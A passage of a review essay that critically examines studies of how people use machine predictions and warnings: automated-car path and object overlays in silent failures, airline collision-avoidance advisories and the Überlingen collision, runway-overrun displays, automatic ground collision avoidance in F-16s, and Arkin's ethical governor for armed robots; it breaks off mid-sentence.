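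Half the participants only looked at the charts, while the other half had to mark each one "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe". Everyone then decided whether to land, saw whether the computer's answer matched theirs, and made a final decision. The computer was always right in the first round, which had 90 participants, and right 60% of the time in the second, which had another 90.

Rating the charts made no significant difference in either round to participants' first decisions, their final decisions or how often they went along with the computer when it was wrong. It also tended to make the task more demanding and frustrating. Srivastava and colleagues at one point call the technique effective with an unreliable computer, because people who rated the charts agreed with the computer slightly less. Their tests don't support that claim, and their conclusion is more cautious.

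The shading may explain the result, because participants could rate a chart correctly from its colour without considering whether the landing as a whole was a good idea. Ratings that required more thought might work better, but they would take longer.

Participants did better with the charts if they first saw the landing conditions, including the weather, navigation satellite positions and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere. In the first round, these participants usually agreed with the computer in 80–95% of cases before seeing its verdict, compared with 60–85% for those who saw only the charts. In the second round, they were less likely to accept its wrong verdicts (p = 0.0006), but at best they still accepted about 40% of them.

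Only the second round can show whether people rely on the computer too much. In the first round the computer never made a mistake, so participants were always right to follow it. Even so, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh had already concluded from that round, in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, that information about conditions reduces over-reliance.

Even the second round favoured participants who saw the conditions, because the computer failed in particular weather that only they could learn to recognise. They also saw the computer's separate judgement of whether the conditions were risky, which was always correct, even when its later landing recommendation was wrong. They may have understood the situation better, or they may only have noticed that the computer had called the conditions risky and then recommended landing anyway. A test without that judgement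 would show whether people can use the weather report on their own.

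## Showing a driver what an automated car is about to do

The helicopter and airline pilots had to choose among several options, but in a partly automated car the software has already chosen one. It steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road, and its plan goes ahead unless the driver takes over. A display of that plan is useful if it helps the driver notice a bad plan in time to intervene.

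*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such displays in a particularly hard case, where the car is about to hit something and gives no warning.

### Why an alarm can't help

Most research on handing control back to drivers concerns takeover requests, the alarms that signal a driver to take the wheel. The software issues one only when it detects a problem, such as faded lane markings. In a *silent failure*, the software doesn't detect the problem. For example, if it misses a pedestrian stepping into the road, it compares its planned path with its list of detected objects, finds the path clear and drives on. A more sensitive alarm wouldn't help, because nothing in the software's data indicates danger. Wang and colleagues cite two crashes, of a Tesla in Florida in 2016 and an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, as examples of how such failures can escalate when the driver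 is unaware of the hazard.

Some silent failures are easier to catch automatically. If the car has detected the pedestrian but its planned path still runs through them, a second program could compare the path with the detection and raise an alarm. If the car has not detected the pedestrian, the program has nothing to compare, so a person has to watch the road.

### One pedestrian, four windscreens

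Wang and colleagues used a simulated head-up display that drew graphics over the driver's view so they appeared to lie on the road. One group of drivers had no overlay. A second saw a labelled box around each object the car had detected, blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for things like traffic lights. A third saw the car's planned path as a green line reaching 3 to 5 seconds ahead, with shading to show how much room the car had to brake or steer. A fourth saw both the boxes and the path.

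In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses from the right against a red light. The table shows what each group has to go on.

| Overlay | If the car detects the pedestrian | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | The car slows | The car doesn't slow |
| Detected objects | A blue box surrounds the pedestrian | The pedestrian has no box |
| Planned path | The green line avoids the pedestrian | The line runs through the pedestrian |
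| Both | A box, and a line that avoids it | No box, and a line through the pedestrian |

At 50 km/h (an assumed speed), the line would extend about 42 to 69 metres, so it could cross the pedestrian several seconds before the car got there. A driver without the overlay would have to wait for the car to fail to brake, and might at first assume it was about to. A driver with only the boxes would have to notice that one was missing, much as the students in the Australian experiments had to notice a missing storm symbol. A driver with both overlays could also see from the missing box why the line was wrong.

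### Predicting the movement and predicting the collision

Level 3 SA here means predicting both where the car will go and whether it will hit anyone. The green line shows only the car's predicted path. To predict a collision, the driver still has to see the pedestrian, judge where they will be in a few seconds and work out that the car will be there too.

The car's software hasn't detected the pedestrian, so it can't predict the collision or brake to avoid it. A display of predicted consequences can therefore show only the harms that the software has found, while a display of predicted movement can also reveal one it has missed, if the driver is watching. The driver can see the road directly, unlike the operator of the truck with the jammed river gauge, who had no other view of the ford.

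A designer could also draw the predicted paths of other road users. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews earlier research in which showing the car's own path raised trust, but showing other road users' predicted paths raised cognitive load. The display also would not show a path for a pedestrian the car had failed to detect.

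Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, discuss another kind of prediction, about what the car would do if the scene changed. A driver passing a parked van might want to know whether the car would brake or swerve if a child ran out. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that people usually care more about what the car is doing now and why than about such hypothetical cases. Knowing what the car would do would also reassure the driver only if the car could be relied on to detect the child.

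### What the drivers did

The experiment had 48 drivers aged 23 to 42, with 12 for each overlay. Half drove by day and half by night. All owned or knew about cars with automated features. After practising on one silent failure, each driver met six more on a simulated city route. Three involved hazards in plain view, such as roadworks, and three involved hidden ones, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds.

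Across all four groups, drivers took over in 186 of 218 recorded failures (85%), with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. Forty-eight drivers with six failures each should give 288 failures, and Wang and colleagues don't explain what happened to the other 70. Depending on how those turned out, the true takeover rate could be from 65% to 89%.

A takeover also counted as a success whether or not it would have prevented a crash. The simulator paused as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way, then skipped the rest of the event. A car doing 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop on a dry road once its brakes are fully on. It has about 15 metres with 1.1 seconds left, which is just enough, but only 7 metres with half a second left, so it would still hit the pedestrian at about 33 km/h unless the driver steered around them.

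After each event, drivers rated their SA, using SART, and their trust in the car. The table shows the reliable differences from the group with no overlay. Across all drivers, SA ratings averaged 5.2 and ranged from 2.3 to 7, while trust ratings averaged 46 and ranged from 0 to 91.

| Overlay | Self-rated SA | Trust | Takeover success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | +0.6 | No reliable change | No reliable change |
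| Planned path | No reliable change | +16 | No reliable change |
| Both | No reliable change | +21 | No reliable change |

The boxes improved situational awareness the most and the path improved trust the most, but no overlay had a reliable direct effect on whether drivers took over. Lighting and the visibility of the hazard mattered much more. Drivers had about a second longer to spare when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden, and about 0.6 seconds less at night than by day.

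This is weak evidence that the overlays don't work, because only 12 drivers used each one. The researchers calculated that the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

Drivers with both overlays rated their SA lower than drivers with boxes alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the fuller display overloaded the drivers, but they didn't include a workload questionnaire, so this is a guess. Seeing the line run through a pedestrian may instead have made the drivers realise how little they had understood a moment earlier.

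Drivers who had seen the car's planned path rated their trust in it higher than those who hadn't, even though it had just failed, so the extra trust is hard to see as a benefit. Perhaps they trusted the car to show its planned path, which it had done, rather than to drive safely. A designer would want to know which, because only trust in the car's driving would tempt a driver to look away.

### Did awareness lead to takeovers?

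Wang and colleagues argue that the overlays improved takeovers indirectly, by improving SA. They tested this with a path analysis, which estimates the link from overlay to SA and the link from SA to a successful takeover, then multiplies the two to get the indirect effect. For the boxes, the links were 0.84 and 0.51, giving an indirect effect of 0.43 (in the model's own units, not percentages). The indirect effect was statistically reliable for all three overlays.

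Adding the direct effects makes the result less encouraging. For the planned path, the indirect effect was +0.33 and the direct effect was −0.34, so the total was about zero. The direct estimate is very imprecise, so showing the path may have helped or harmed, but the analysis doesn't show that seeing it made drivers take over more often.

The second link is also doubtful. The experimenters assigned the overlays at random, so a difference in SA between groups is probably due to the overlays. But they couldn't randomize SA itself, and drivers rated it after the event, when someone who had avoided a pedestrian would probably feel more aware than someone who had hit one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings. They also found that higher ratings went with a pattern of brain activity associated with visual attention. This offers some reassurance, but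 the model explained only about 5% of the variation in that activity.

They also write in their discussion that drivers were more aware at night, and attribute this to extra vigilance. But in their results, situational awareness ratings were 0.25 lower at night. The results are probably right, since drivers also took over less often and later in the dark.

### Other experiments on showing the path

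Earlier simulator experiments give stronger support for showing the planned path. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Driving Simulation Study Showed Trajectory Pointers in Automated Driving Systems Improved Driver Interventions* (2024) summarises an experiment in which 48 people saw a continuous display of where the car was heading. The display cut collisions by 56–90% in scenarios where the car might fail to detect an obstacle. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which projecting the path on the windscreen improved responses to silent failures, though they consider its hazards relatively simple. A path shown running through an obstacle straight ahead may be easier to interpret than one through a busy junction.

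A display may add less when an alarm sounds. In *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a simulator experiment with 64 people, a display that explained the situation did not significantly reduce takeover time compared with a basic one. The alarm had already signaled drivers to act, and an explanation takes time to read.

Displays can also draw attention away from the road. In *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, Zhou, Luo and Kaner (2025) tested three head-up displays on 18 young drivers: a simple picture of the car and its lane, a moving picture of the surrounding traffic, and graphics laid over the real road. Drivers looked at the moving traffic picture most often, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that it tends to reduce situational awareness. They also report that takeovers were significantly slower with it than with the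 graphics on the road, but their p-value of 0.09 doesn't support that.

Even graphics on the road can make drivers miss things. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) reviews evidence that people can look straight at something and fail to notice it. In an early NASA experiment with head-up displays, two of eight pilots never noticed an aircraft moving onto their runway. Graphics that match something in the outside world seem to reduce the problem, but a guidance tunnel drawn in the sky seems to make it worse, because it is compelling and corresponds to nothing outside. The boxes in Wang's experiment resemble the first kind of graphic and the green line resembles the tunnel, which might help explain why the boxes did more for SA. But boxes are also risky in a silent failure, because they draw attention to the pedestrians the system has detected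 and not to the one it has missed.

Showing information in stages can reduce clutter. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* (Chen, Li and Chen, 2026) tested this with 21 drivers, who watched videos in which the car asked them to take over with 7 seconds left. Some versions showed the request, the reason and the recommended path all at once. Others showed the request first, the reason after 1.5 seconds and the path after 3. The staged versions made drivers' eye movements more orderly, perhaps partly because there was less to look at. The drivers never had to act, so the study doesn't show whether waiting 3 seconds for the path would have delayed them. Staging also depends on the car making a request, which it doesn't do in a silent failure.

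Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Task-Based AR-HUD in Autonomous Driving*, tried to keep drivers involved by turning parts of the planned path, such as a lane change, into tasks to accept or decline. Their 20 participants felt more engaged but found this display the least comfortable to look at. Sun and Zhao say the display also increased drivers' sense of agency and kept their attention on the road. However, their figures show no reliable change in agency, and they report only ratings, not measurements of where people looked or how well they took over driving.

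Showing drivers what the car plans to do often makes them feel better about it, but may not make anyone safer. *Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* (2024) reports an online experiment in which 394 people watched short driving videos. Those who saw the planned path felt less stressed and found the display more useful, and adding boxes around other road users made it seem more useful still. Less stress is pleasant for a passenger, but a driver who has to catch the car's mistakes may need some stress. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments* describes an older experiment by Helldin and colleagues, in which drivers who saw how uncertain the car was trusted it less and took control sooner.

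### From the simulator to the road

People watching a video can report whether a display is clear or pleasant, but they can't steer or brake. In a simulator they can, though without real danger. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues report in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that drivers have responded to takeover requests faster on real roads than in simulators. This suggests that simulator studies may overestimate how long drivers take to respond to an alarm. It provides little evidence about silent failures, where the driver first has to notice that something is wrong.

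The simulator results for silent failures are probably too optimistic. The drivers in Wang's experiment had practised on a failure and then met six more in one drive, so they had good reason to watch closely. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite a meta-analysis that found drivers take about twice as long to detect a completely unexpected event as one they anticipate. A driver whose car has made no mistakes for a year may have stopped comparing the green line with the road.

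The overlays were also cleaner than a real car's would be. The experimenters recorded the drives beforehand and added the boxes and lines afterwards, leaving out a box or misdirecting a line to reveal each failure. In real traffic, boxes may flicker or fail to appear around people who are in no danger, and a driver who sees this every day will learn to ignore it. Wang and colleagues counted takeovers at the wrong moment as errors, but don't report how many occurred with each overlay. A display that makes drivers brake for every missing box could score well on their test, even though braking unnecessarily is dangerous when a lorry is following.

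## Cockpit warnings against a collision or a runway overrun

Airliners carry systems that predict a collision or runway overrun and tell the pilots how to avoid it. These systems catch people's mistakes, whereas a driver supervising an automated car has to catch the machine's. Airlines have used one of them, which warns of mid-air collisions, since the early 1990s, so aviation has an unusually long record of how people respond to advice against a dangerous action. European radar data suggest that pilots follow the collision system's advice promptly and fully only about half the time.

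### From a prediction to an order

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) is a last resort for when controllers and pilots have both failed to keep two aircraft apart. Most airliners carry a version called TCAS II. It works without any help from the ground, in steps that EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from Europe's air traffic organisation, sets out in detail:

1. Equipment on board sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radios that reply with the aircraft's altitude. From the replies, the computer works out how far away each aircraft is and how fast it is approaching.
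2. The computer divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach.
3. Between 20 and 48 seconds before that moment, a voice announces "Traffic, traffic". This alert prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and get ready to act.
4. Between 15 and 35 seconds before, if the danger remains, the computer issues a resolution advisory (RA), such as "Climb, climb". If both aircraft have the system and both need an RA, their computers coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends.
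5. The computer repeats the calculation every second, and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the RA.

The system uses time because a fixed distance would give too little warning of a fast jet. It directs pilots only up or down because it measures the other aircraft's direction too roughly to recommend a turn.

On a typical instrument, a red zone marks the rates of climb or descent to avoid, and a green zone marks the rate to fly. The display therefore combines a constraint and a recommendation, which the helicopter experiments tested separately. It doesn't show how close the aircraft will pass if the pilots do nothing.

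A collision warning system can't warn of an aircraft it hasn't detected. In 2006 an Embraer jet and a Boeing 737 collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. Neither crew was warned, because the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew knowing.

### One encounter in numbers

Two jets flying straight at each other at the same altitude, each at 480 knots, close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. With the longest warning times, the traffic alert comes when they are 12.8 nautical miles apart and the resolution advisory (RA) when they are 9.3 nautical miles apart, 35 seconds before they would collide.

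The standard assumption is that a pilot reacts within 5 seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of the force of gravity. Reaching the usual climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, takes another 3.1 seconds. By the time the jets meet, the climbing one has gained about

(½ × 25 × 3.1) + (25 × 26.9) ≈ 710 feet.

The next table assumes that one crew obeys at once, and that both aircraft keep to the same rate and receive no further orders.

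| What the other crew does | Height between the aircraft when they meet |
|---|---|
| Also obeys at once | 1,420 feet |
| Reacts after 15 seconds | 1,170 feet |
| Stays level | 710 feet |
| Manoeuvres in the opposite direction to its RA | 0 feet |

Responding slowly reduces the margin, but maneuvering opposite to the warning removes all of it, because both aircraft then climb or descend together. With only 15 seconds of warning, a prompt climb would gain about 210 feet, and a pilot who took 15 seconds to react would gain nothing.

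### What pilots do with the order

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to examine pilots' responses to 1,176 initial RAs that lasted at least eight seconds. They judged the responses by two methods. The strict method checked only whether the aircraft had reached the required climb or descent rate, while the lenient one allowed for the pilot's reaction time and for how fast an airliner can change its motion.

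| Response eight seconds after the RA | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or no response | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

The strict method's 34% is probably far too high. If an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet a minute when the pilot receives an order to climb, it will still be descending at about 550 feet a minute after the standard five-second reaction and three seconds of pulling up. The strict method counts this as an opposite response, even though the pilot has done everything the standard asks. Michalski and Drozdowski also suspect that the method overcounts opposite responses.

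Of the 40% in the lenient column, 31 percentage points are pilots who moved in the right direction but too gently, and only 9 are pilots who did nothing. That is much better than the headline figure suggests. Pilots did worse with orders to climb or descend, following no more than a third of them whichever method the researchers used and however long they waited. Pilots in level flight did worst, fully following only 2 of 38 such orders by the lenient method.

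Obeying an RA seems to keep aircraft farther apart. The comparison covers close encounters, in which the aircraft passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. For orders to climb or descend, vertical separation in the lenient results averaged about 460 feet when pilots followed the RA (7 cases), 280 feet when they did nothing (26 cases) and 100 feet when they did the opposite (2 cases). With so few cases, the exact figures mean little. The comparison excludes any pilot whose prompt response put more than 1,000 feet between the aircraft, so it may understate the benefit of obeying.

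### The aircraft in the window

The radar study couldn't show why pilots disobeyed. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) surveyed 3,800 pilots from 90 countries online. They reported not following, or not following precisely, about 11% of the RAs they had received in the previous five years. This looks far better than the radar result, but pilots who climb too gently may well believe that they have obeyed. The survey figure is close to the 10% of cases in which the lenient method found no response or an opposite one.

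The survey collected 131 answers about why pilots had not followed an RA:

- 45% said they could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it.
- 15% said the RA ended before they could respond.
- 11% said they were too near the ground.
- 5% said they didn't trust the system.
- 4% said a controller had told them to do something else.

EUROCONTROL accepts about 38% of the answers as possibly legitimate, including that the RA was short or that the aircraft was close to the ground. It does not accept seeing the other aircraft as a reason. The pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and even the right one may be about to climb or descend in response to its own RA.

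In 2011, one of two Boeing 757s received an order to climb but continued descending. Its crew reported that they had the other aircraft in sight throughout. *TCAS RA Survey*, on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports that the other crew had correctly begun to descend, then received a second order to reverse and climb. The first crew's view of the traffic may have been accurate, but by acting on it they made the other crew's job harder. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's training guidance, *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, warns that ignoring such an order can leave the other aircraft with less protection than if the first had no collision avoidance system.

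Almost half of the RAs that pilots didn't follow came below 3,000 feet, compared with about one in seven of those they did. Pilots near an airport are busy, expect to see other traffic and may have to abandon a landing if they follow an RA. Hearing "Traffic, traffic" first made little difference. Pilots had received that alert before 80% of the RAs they followed and 76% of those they didn't.

### Überlingen

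Only a few pilots blamed a controller's instruction, but a conflict between such an instruction and a cockpit warning led to one of Europe's worst mid-air collisions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed this late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. At about the same time, the collision avoidance system in the Tupolev issued a command to climb, and the one in the Boeing issued a command to descend.

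The Boeing's crew obeyed their RA, and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller didn't know about either RA. The appendices to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, record the confusion in the Tupolev's cockpit. One crew member said, "It says 'climb'", and another replied, "He is guiding us down." Eight seconds before the collision, the system issued a command to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

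The Tupolev's crew had two contradictory orders and no way to tell which was based on better information. Their display did not show that the Boeing had been ordered to descend. That information would have made the danger of descending obvious. The crew could see the Boeing in the last minute, but this did not prevent the collision.

The accident also exposed a flaw in the software version on both aircraft. It could reverse an RA if one crew didn't comply, but not while the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, as these did during their descent. A near-collision in Japan the year before had involved a similar conflict between a controller's instruction and an RA. The pilots avoided a collision by swerving at the last moment, which injured 100 people, but all 677 on board the two aircraft survived.

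The rules on whom to obey had been unclear. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators criticised ambiguous international procedures and the Swiss air traffic company that employed the controller. Eight weeks after the collision, the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, sent its member states a letter, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), telling them to stress that pilots must follow an RA even if a controller contradicts it, and must never manoeuvre against it. ICAO linked the letter to an accident report that investigators had already published, so Überlingen can't have been the only reason for it.

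Under current rules, pilots report "TCAS RA" to the controller, who must then stop giving instructions that would change the aircraft's path. Until the danger has passed, the controller is not responsible for keeping those aircraft apart. The newer software, version 7.1, can reverse an RA when two aircraft are descending or climbing together. It does so only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first RA and at least four remain, so that pilots have time to respond to both orders. Europe required this version on new aircraft from 2012 and on existing ones from the end of 2015.

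Pilots do not always follow a collision warning, even when it clearly takes priority over a controller's instruction. In 2011, two experienced pilots who were also managers at their airline followed a controller's instruction to descend while their collision-avoidance system was commanding a climb. They passed within 0.6 nautical miles of another aircraft, with only 50 feet of vertical separation. Investigators could not explain why the pilots had followed the controller instead of the system.

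### Practice and plainer orders

A European airline's records suggest about one RA for every 6,500 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would therefore receive one roughly every eight years, so most practice has to happen in a simulator. According to SKYbrary's account of the survey, pilots reacted better to real RAs if their trainers had not warned them about simulated ones. Only about 30% of training included the hardest cases, which are orders to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude.

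In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) tested several ways to improve compliance. Training improved it, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. The display result fits the survey, since pilots who already trust their own view of the traffic may not need more information about it. An automatic response to RAs made full compliance more common overall, but greatly reduced compliance with orders to climb through the other aircraft's altitude, the case pilots practise least.

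Clearer wording has also helped remove one source of error. An older RA, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots did the opposite, including 15 in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off", which pilots can follow without interpreting the instrument.

### When the alarm is unnecessary

Engineers worried about false alarms from the start. Prototypes from the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged tests, but near busy airports they would have set off so many unnecessary alarms that crews would have stopped believing them.

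Today's collision-avoidance systems still produce some unnecessary resolution advisories (RAs), mostly because the computer has no data on where the pilot intends to stop climbing. Suppose a controller has cleared an aircraft to climb to a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft. If it is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute when it is 1,500 feet below the other, it is 30 seconds from the other's altitude at that rate, which is soon enough to trigger an RA. The computer issues the RA even though the autopilot is about to level off. At 1,500 feet a minute, the predicted time would be 60 seconds, too long to trigger one. ICAO therefore recommends that pilots slow to that rate or less for the last 1,000 feet before their assigned level when they know that another aircraft is near the next level.

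About two-thirds of the RAs in the European data were orders to level off. Pilots and controllers often consider these orders a nuisance, yet pilots followed them more often than orders to climb or descend. By the lenient method, pilots were following 62–69% of them after eight seconds. A likely reason is that the pilots were about to level off anyway. This suggests that how much an order disrupts a pilot's plan may matter as much as whether it seems necessary.

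The compliance figures can't separate disuse (rejecting correct advice) from justified rejection, because they don't show which RAs were needed. Under ICAO's definition, whether an RA was a nuisance depends on how close the aircraft would have come without it, and working that out requires analysing the recorded data. A pilot with half a minute to act can't make that judgement. Following an unnecessary RA usually moves the aircraft a few hundred feet and gives the controller some extra work, while ignoring a necessary one can kill everyone on two aircraft. It is therefore reasonable to require pilots to follow RAs almost automatically.

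Designers can instead reduce the number of unnecessary RAs. Airbus offers a function that makes fewer RAs necessary by slowing the climb or descent as the aircraft nears its chosen level, and another that helps the crew fly them. A newer collision avoidance system, ACAS Xa, replaces many of the fixed rules with a table of the best actions. Engineers calculated the table in advance from a statistical model of air traffic, balancing the risk of collision against needless alerts. Europe approved the system in March 2025.

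### Showing where the aircraft will stop

A resolution advisory (RA) takes most of the judgement away from the pilot. A runway-overrun system shows its prediction first and gives an order only if it predicts an overrun. Overruns are common enough to justify such a system. Airbus' *Safety innovation 5* (2022) puts runway excursions during landing, off the end or the side, at about 20% of all reported occurrences.

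Airbus introduced its Runway Overrun Prevention System on the A380 in 2009. *The Runway Overrun Prevention System* (Airbus, 2009) explains that once the aircraft descends to 500 feet above the ground, the map display shows two lines across the runway. One marks the predicted stopping point on a dry surface and the other on a wet one. The computer keeps updating both lines to account for changes in the wind, an approach that is too high, or a long float above the runway before touchdown.

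For example, an aircraft is due to touch down 450 metres along a 2,000-metre runway at 135 knots, or about 69 metres a second. If it slows by 2.5 metres per second every second on a dry surface and by 1.8 on a wet one, the distances needed after touchdown are

- dry: 69.4² / (2 × 2.5) ≈ 965 metres, so the aircraft stops at about 1,415 metres;
- wet: 69.4² / (2 × 1.8) ≈ 1,340 metres, so it stops at about 1,790 metres.

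Both lines are on the runway. If the aircraft then floats for an extra five seconds, both move about 350 metres farther. The dry line is still on the runway, but the wet one is now 140 metres beyond the end. On a wet runway, an alert prompts the crew to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. After touchdown it is usually too late for that, so the alerts call for maximum braking and reverse thrust. On the A380 and A350, the brakes apply maximum force by themselves if the crew has armed the automatic braking.

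Neither line accounts for snow. If the aircraft in the example could slow by only 1.2 metres per second every second on snow, it would need about 2,460 metres to stop even without the float, but the wet line would still show it stopping at 1,790 metres. Airbus' *Using aircraft as sensors to prevent runway overrun* (2024) describes an overrun on a runway that snow had made slipperier than expected. Inaccurate wind information and too little braking also contributed. Airbus has since enabled aircraft to measure how well their brakes work on landing, so that crews can report slippery runways to others.

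There is little evidence that the system prevents overruns. In a 2011 industry presentation to ICAO, Lelaie said the design aim was to prevent overruns without significantly increasing abandoned landings, but this was a goal rather than a measured result. Airbus (2017) reported that by November 2017, 860 aircraft had the system and had made 1,355,000 landings. Showing a benefit would also require the number of overruns and a comparison with similar aircraft that lack the system. If those aircraft overran once in every million landings, only one or two overruns would be expected in 1,355,000 landings even without the system.

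### Landings that pilots should abandon

Long before airlines had this display, they had a rule that crews should abandon the landing and go around if the approach was unstable at a set height, such as 1,000 feet. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is too fast, too high or not yet ready to land. In 2017 the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, reported that about 3 or 4% of approaches were unstable and that crews abandoned only about 3% of those. This means that out of 1,000 approaches, about 35 are unstable and crews abandon about one of them.

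The Foundation's research found that many pilots considered the risk low and the criteria unrealistic, and that airline managers often did little to enforce them. Crews who continued an unstable approach also tended to communicate less about the problem. Experience probably reinforces these attitudes, since most such approaches end in a safe landing. Going around also has risks, because the crew must perform a manoeuvre they rarely practise, close to the ground and at short notice.

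Comparing this 3% with the 55% for RAs can't show that a prediction works better than a rule, because the situations differ in too many ways. A pilot who receives an RA hears a specific order and has seconds to act, while one on an unstable approach can see the runway and hope to correct the problem before reaching it. Even so, the overrun display addresses one of the pilots' objections. The rule treats a slightly fast approach the same on a long, dry runway as on a short, wet one, whereas the display shows whether the extra speed matters. A favorable prediction isn't enough reason to continue, though, because an unstable approach can also end in a hard landing or a crash short of the runway.

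### When the pilot can't respond

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may not believe it. The US Air Force therefore began equipping its F-16s in 2014 with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of the aircraft.

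The computer continually predicts the path of an emergency recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It flies this recovery when further delay would leave too little room, then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot passed out during training over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive while the instructor was radioing the student to recover.

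The designers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because they expected pilots to switch off a system that caused harm or interfered with low flying. The pilot can override the system, which intervenes only after a pilot aware of the danger would normally have pulled up. Intervening this late makes unnecessary interventions rare but leaves less margin for error in the map or the predicted path.

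Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first year of service and found that most accepted and trusted it, though with some healthy scepticism. Reports of lives saved strengthened their trust, and pilots didn't think that an activation would damage their reputation. The interviews also showed, unexpectedly, that the cockpit cue for when the system is close to taking over could change how pilots fly. A pilot might start using the cue to judge how low it is safe to fly.

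## Software that predicts harm and objects to an order

Cockpit warning systems predict crashes, which pilots want to avoid. Some roboticists have designed software for a harder case, in which the operator wants a harmful action, such as an attack on enemy fighters at a funeral. The operator may not have noticed the harm, or may think it justified.

Two designs have shaped much of this work. One checks an action against rules, and the other simulates what the action would lead to.

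### A governor for an armed robot

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the rule-checking design with US Army funding. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a component that can block or change a robot's attack before the weapons fire. The governor is named after James Watt's device, which kept steam engines within safe limits.

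The governor uses two lists. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when its forces may fire. Obligations come from the rules for the particular mission and specify what the robot must attack. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, give the checks in order:

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty?
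2. Is the attack free of every prohibition?
3. Does at least one obligation require the attack?
4. Can the robot keep the damage in proportion to the target's military importance? To find out, the software searches through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and their property.

If the answer to any question is no, the robot doesn't fire.

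In one simulated mission, a drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral, inside a zone where it may attack. The drone's other software orders an attack on any enemy it identifies. But attacking a target close to a cultural landmark is prohibited, and the cemetery counts as one. The governor blocks the attack and reports the prohibition so the human commander can learn why. The scenario loosely follows a real 2006 case in which the US military decided not to bomb a Taliban funeral.

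The funeral attack fails the second check, but only the fourth predicts consequences. If the software follows the list literally, it will object at the second check and never estimate how many mourners would die. The commander would learn the reason for the objection (Level 2 in the SAT model) but not the projected outcome (Level 3), which could matter just as much in deciding whether to overrule the objection.

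Another component checks the predictions after an attack. If the attack did more harm than the robot estimated, the software adds to a running score, which Arkin and colleagues call "guilt", though they don't suggest that the robot feels any. As the score rises, the software disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum score, it disables all of them until people have reviewed the mission. This limits the damage from bad predictions, but the first one may already have killed somebody. The designers also scale the score by the mission's importance, so the same deaths add less to it when the mission is more important.

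### What it takes to overrule the governor

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) adds a "responsibility advisor" for the people who send the robot out. Before a mission, it checks the operator's identity and training. It then presents the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, with related cases from the news. After these, it presents any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator accepts each one, then types their name to take responsibility for the mission.

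The operator can also override the governor during the mission, in either direction.

| Governor's setting | Operator's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | None | Robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Override | Robot can fire |
| May fire | None | Robot can fire |
| May fire | Override | Robot cannot fire |

One person can stop an attack immediately. Allowing a forbidden attack is deliberately much harder:

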